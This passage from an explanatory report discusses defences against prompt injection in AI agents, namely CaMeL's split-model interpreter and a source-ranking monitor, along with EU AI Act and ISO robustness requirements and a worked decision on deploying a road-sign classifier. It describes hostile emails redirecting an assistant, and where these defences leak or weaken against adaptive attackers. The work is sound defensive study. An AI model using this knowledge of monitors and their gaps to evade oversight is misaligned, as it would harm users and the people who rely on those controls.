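CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. One model plans the task from the user's request and never receives outside material. The other reads the outside material and can only return values, such as a date or a summary, to the interpreter. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and these labels, then allows or blocks the call.

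Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise today's mail and send the summary to a colleague. The plan is to read the mail, summarise it, look up the colleague's address and send the message. A hostile email can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards the mailbox. If the plan took the address from an email instead, the address would carry that email's label, and a suitable policy would block any message to it.

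The policies have to be right. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes CaMeL as the first defence of this type with formal security guarantees, but notes that CaMeL's developers acknowledge remaining side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak, such as through the timing of a step. How well the agent still does its work has to be measured. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, with a fairly modest loss in completed tasks.

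*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) distinguishes proof from measurement more sharply. Its system ranks inputs by source, from most to least trusted: the operator, the user, retrieved documents and the web. A value that combines several inputs gets the lowest rank among them. A monitor outside the model takes the task only from the highest-ranked source and permits an action only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough.

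Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a low-ranked source changed the task or authorised an action. Combining more inputs can only lower a rank, so the result extends to longer chains of inputs. The proof holds however the model behaves, as long as the operator labels every source correctly and nobody has tampered with the monitor or the part that carries out actions.

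There is no such proof for the text of the answer. The system has the model strip commands from lower-ranked material before using it, which raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the share was 87% (95% interval 70% to 95%). That is probably too optimistic for a persistent attacker, because these attackers had only ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios, far fewer than the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. The reported loss of quality on ordinary tasks, about 4%, corresponds to one task out of 30.

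The two claims about the email assistant from the discussion of threat models therefore need different evidence. Limits on what the assistant is authorised to do can support the claim that no mailbox content reaches an unapproved destination, provided that they cover web requests as well as mail. They give almost no support to the claim that the assistant never presents a fraudulent invoice as genuine, because that failure occurs in the text it writes. On this evidence, a company could let the assistant read and summarise mail, but should still require a person to check each invoice against an independent record before paying it.

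### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The article mentions adversarial inputs and poisoning but does not set a minimum robust accuracy. As *Auto-ART* points out, it also does not specify how to test robustness, so the same model could look robust or vulnerable depending on the tests its developer chose.

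*Auto-ART* gives August 2026 as the date from which the EU AI Act's high-risk obligations apply. However, in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers therefore have to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their type of product. The Act leaves road vehicles mainly to their own approval rules, and its requirements apply to them only through changes to those rules.

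The ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, Part 2 covers formal methods, including the proofs described earlier, and Part 3, which was still a draft in early 2026, covers statistical methods. The standards can help an assessor state a property and choose a suitable method, but they do not specify how robust a road-sign classifier has to be. The developer, the customer and any authority that approves the product still have to decide that.

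### The decision on the road-sign classifier

The hypothetical road-sign classifier correctly classifies 94% of unaltered pictures, and its robust accuracy against digital changes of up to 8/255 is between 41% and 54%. Nobody has tested it with stickers. Its developer proposes four uses.

| Proposed use | Decision |
|---|---|
| Listing road signs for a maintenance department, whose staff check each sign before replacing it | Permitted |
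| Showing the speed limit to a driver | Permitted with conditions |
| Accepting the public's photographs of signs without review | Refused |
| Deciding alone when a car stops or how fast it drives | Refused |

For the maintenance list, 94% is the relevant figure, because few people would gain from corrupting the list and a mistake leads to an unnecessary visit or a delayed repair.

The digital attacks best represent photographs from the public, because a stranger controls every pixel. The tester's attacks have already shown that the model does not resist changes of 8/255. The department could still accept these photographs if a person reviewed them.

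The digital result matters less for a car, because someone who can alter individual pixels between the camera and the classifier has already broken into the car's computer and may be able to do worse. Stickers are the more realistic threat, and there is no evidence on whether the classifier resists them. Even without an attacker, a 6% error rate is far too high for a component that alone decides whether a car stops. The developer could ask again after greatly reducing that rate and passing the sticker test described in the earlier claim, but even then the car should have a second source of information.

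The speed display is acceptable because a wrong reading cannot control the car. To ensure this, neither the wiring nor the software may let the display control the brakes or the engine. The display must also compare each reading with a map. If the two disagree, it shows the lower limit and marks it as uncertain, so a forged sign cannot raise the displayed limit where the map has one. Where the map has no limit, the display marks every reading as unconfirmed. The driver must also know that the display can be wrong.

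Cars report each disagreement with the map and its location. If each car misread a given sign independently 6% of the time, an alarm that goes off when at least five of ten passing cars misread a sign would produce about 15 false alarms per 100,000 signs. There will be more alarms than that, because errors cluster when every car sees the same faded paint or overhanging branch. An inspector should visit the sign after any alarm, since a sign that half the cars misread needs attention even if nobody has attacked it.

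The permission applies to one version of the classifier, with one type of camera, in the countries whose signs the test covered. The developer has to repeat the tests after retraining or compressing the network, changing the camera or its image processing, or entering a country with different signs. If an inspector reports deliberate tampering, the developer has to run a new test that adds that kind of tampering to the attacks. A new test is also required before connecting the display to the car's speed control, even if the classifier stays the same. Publishing the network's parameters would not require a new test, because the tests already gave the attacker full access.
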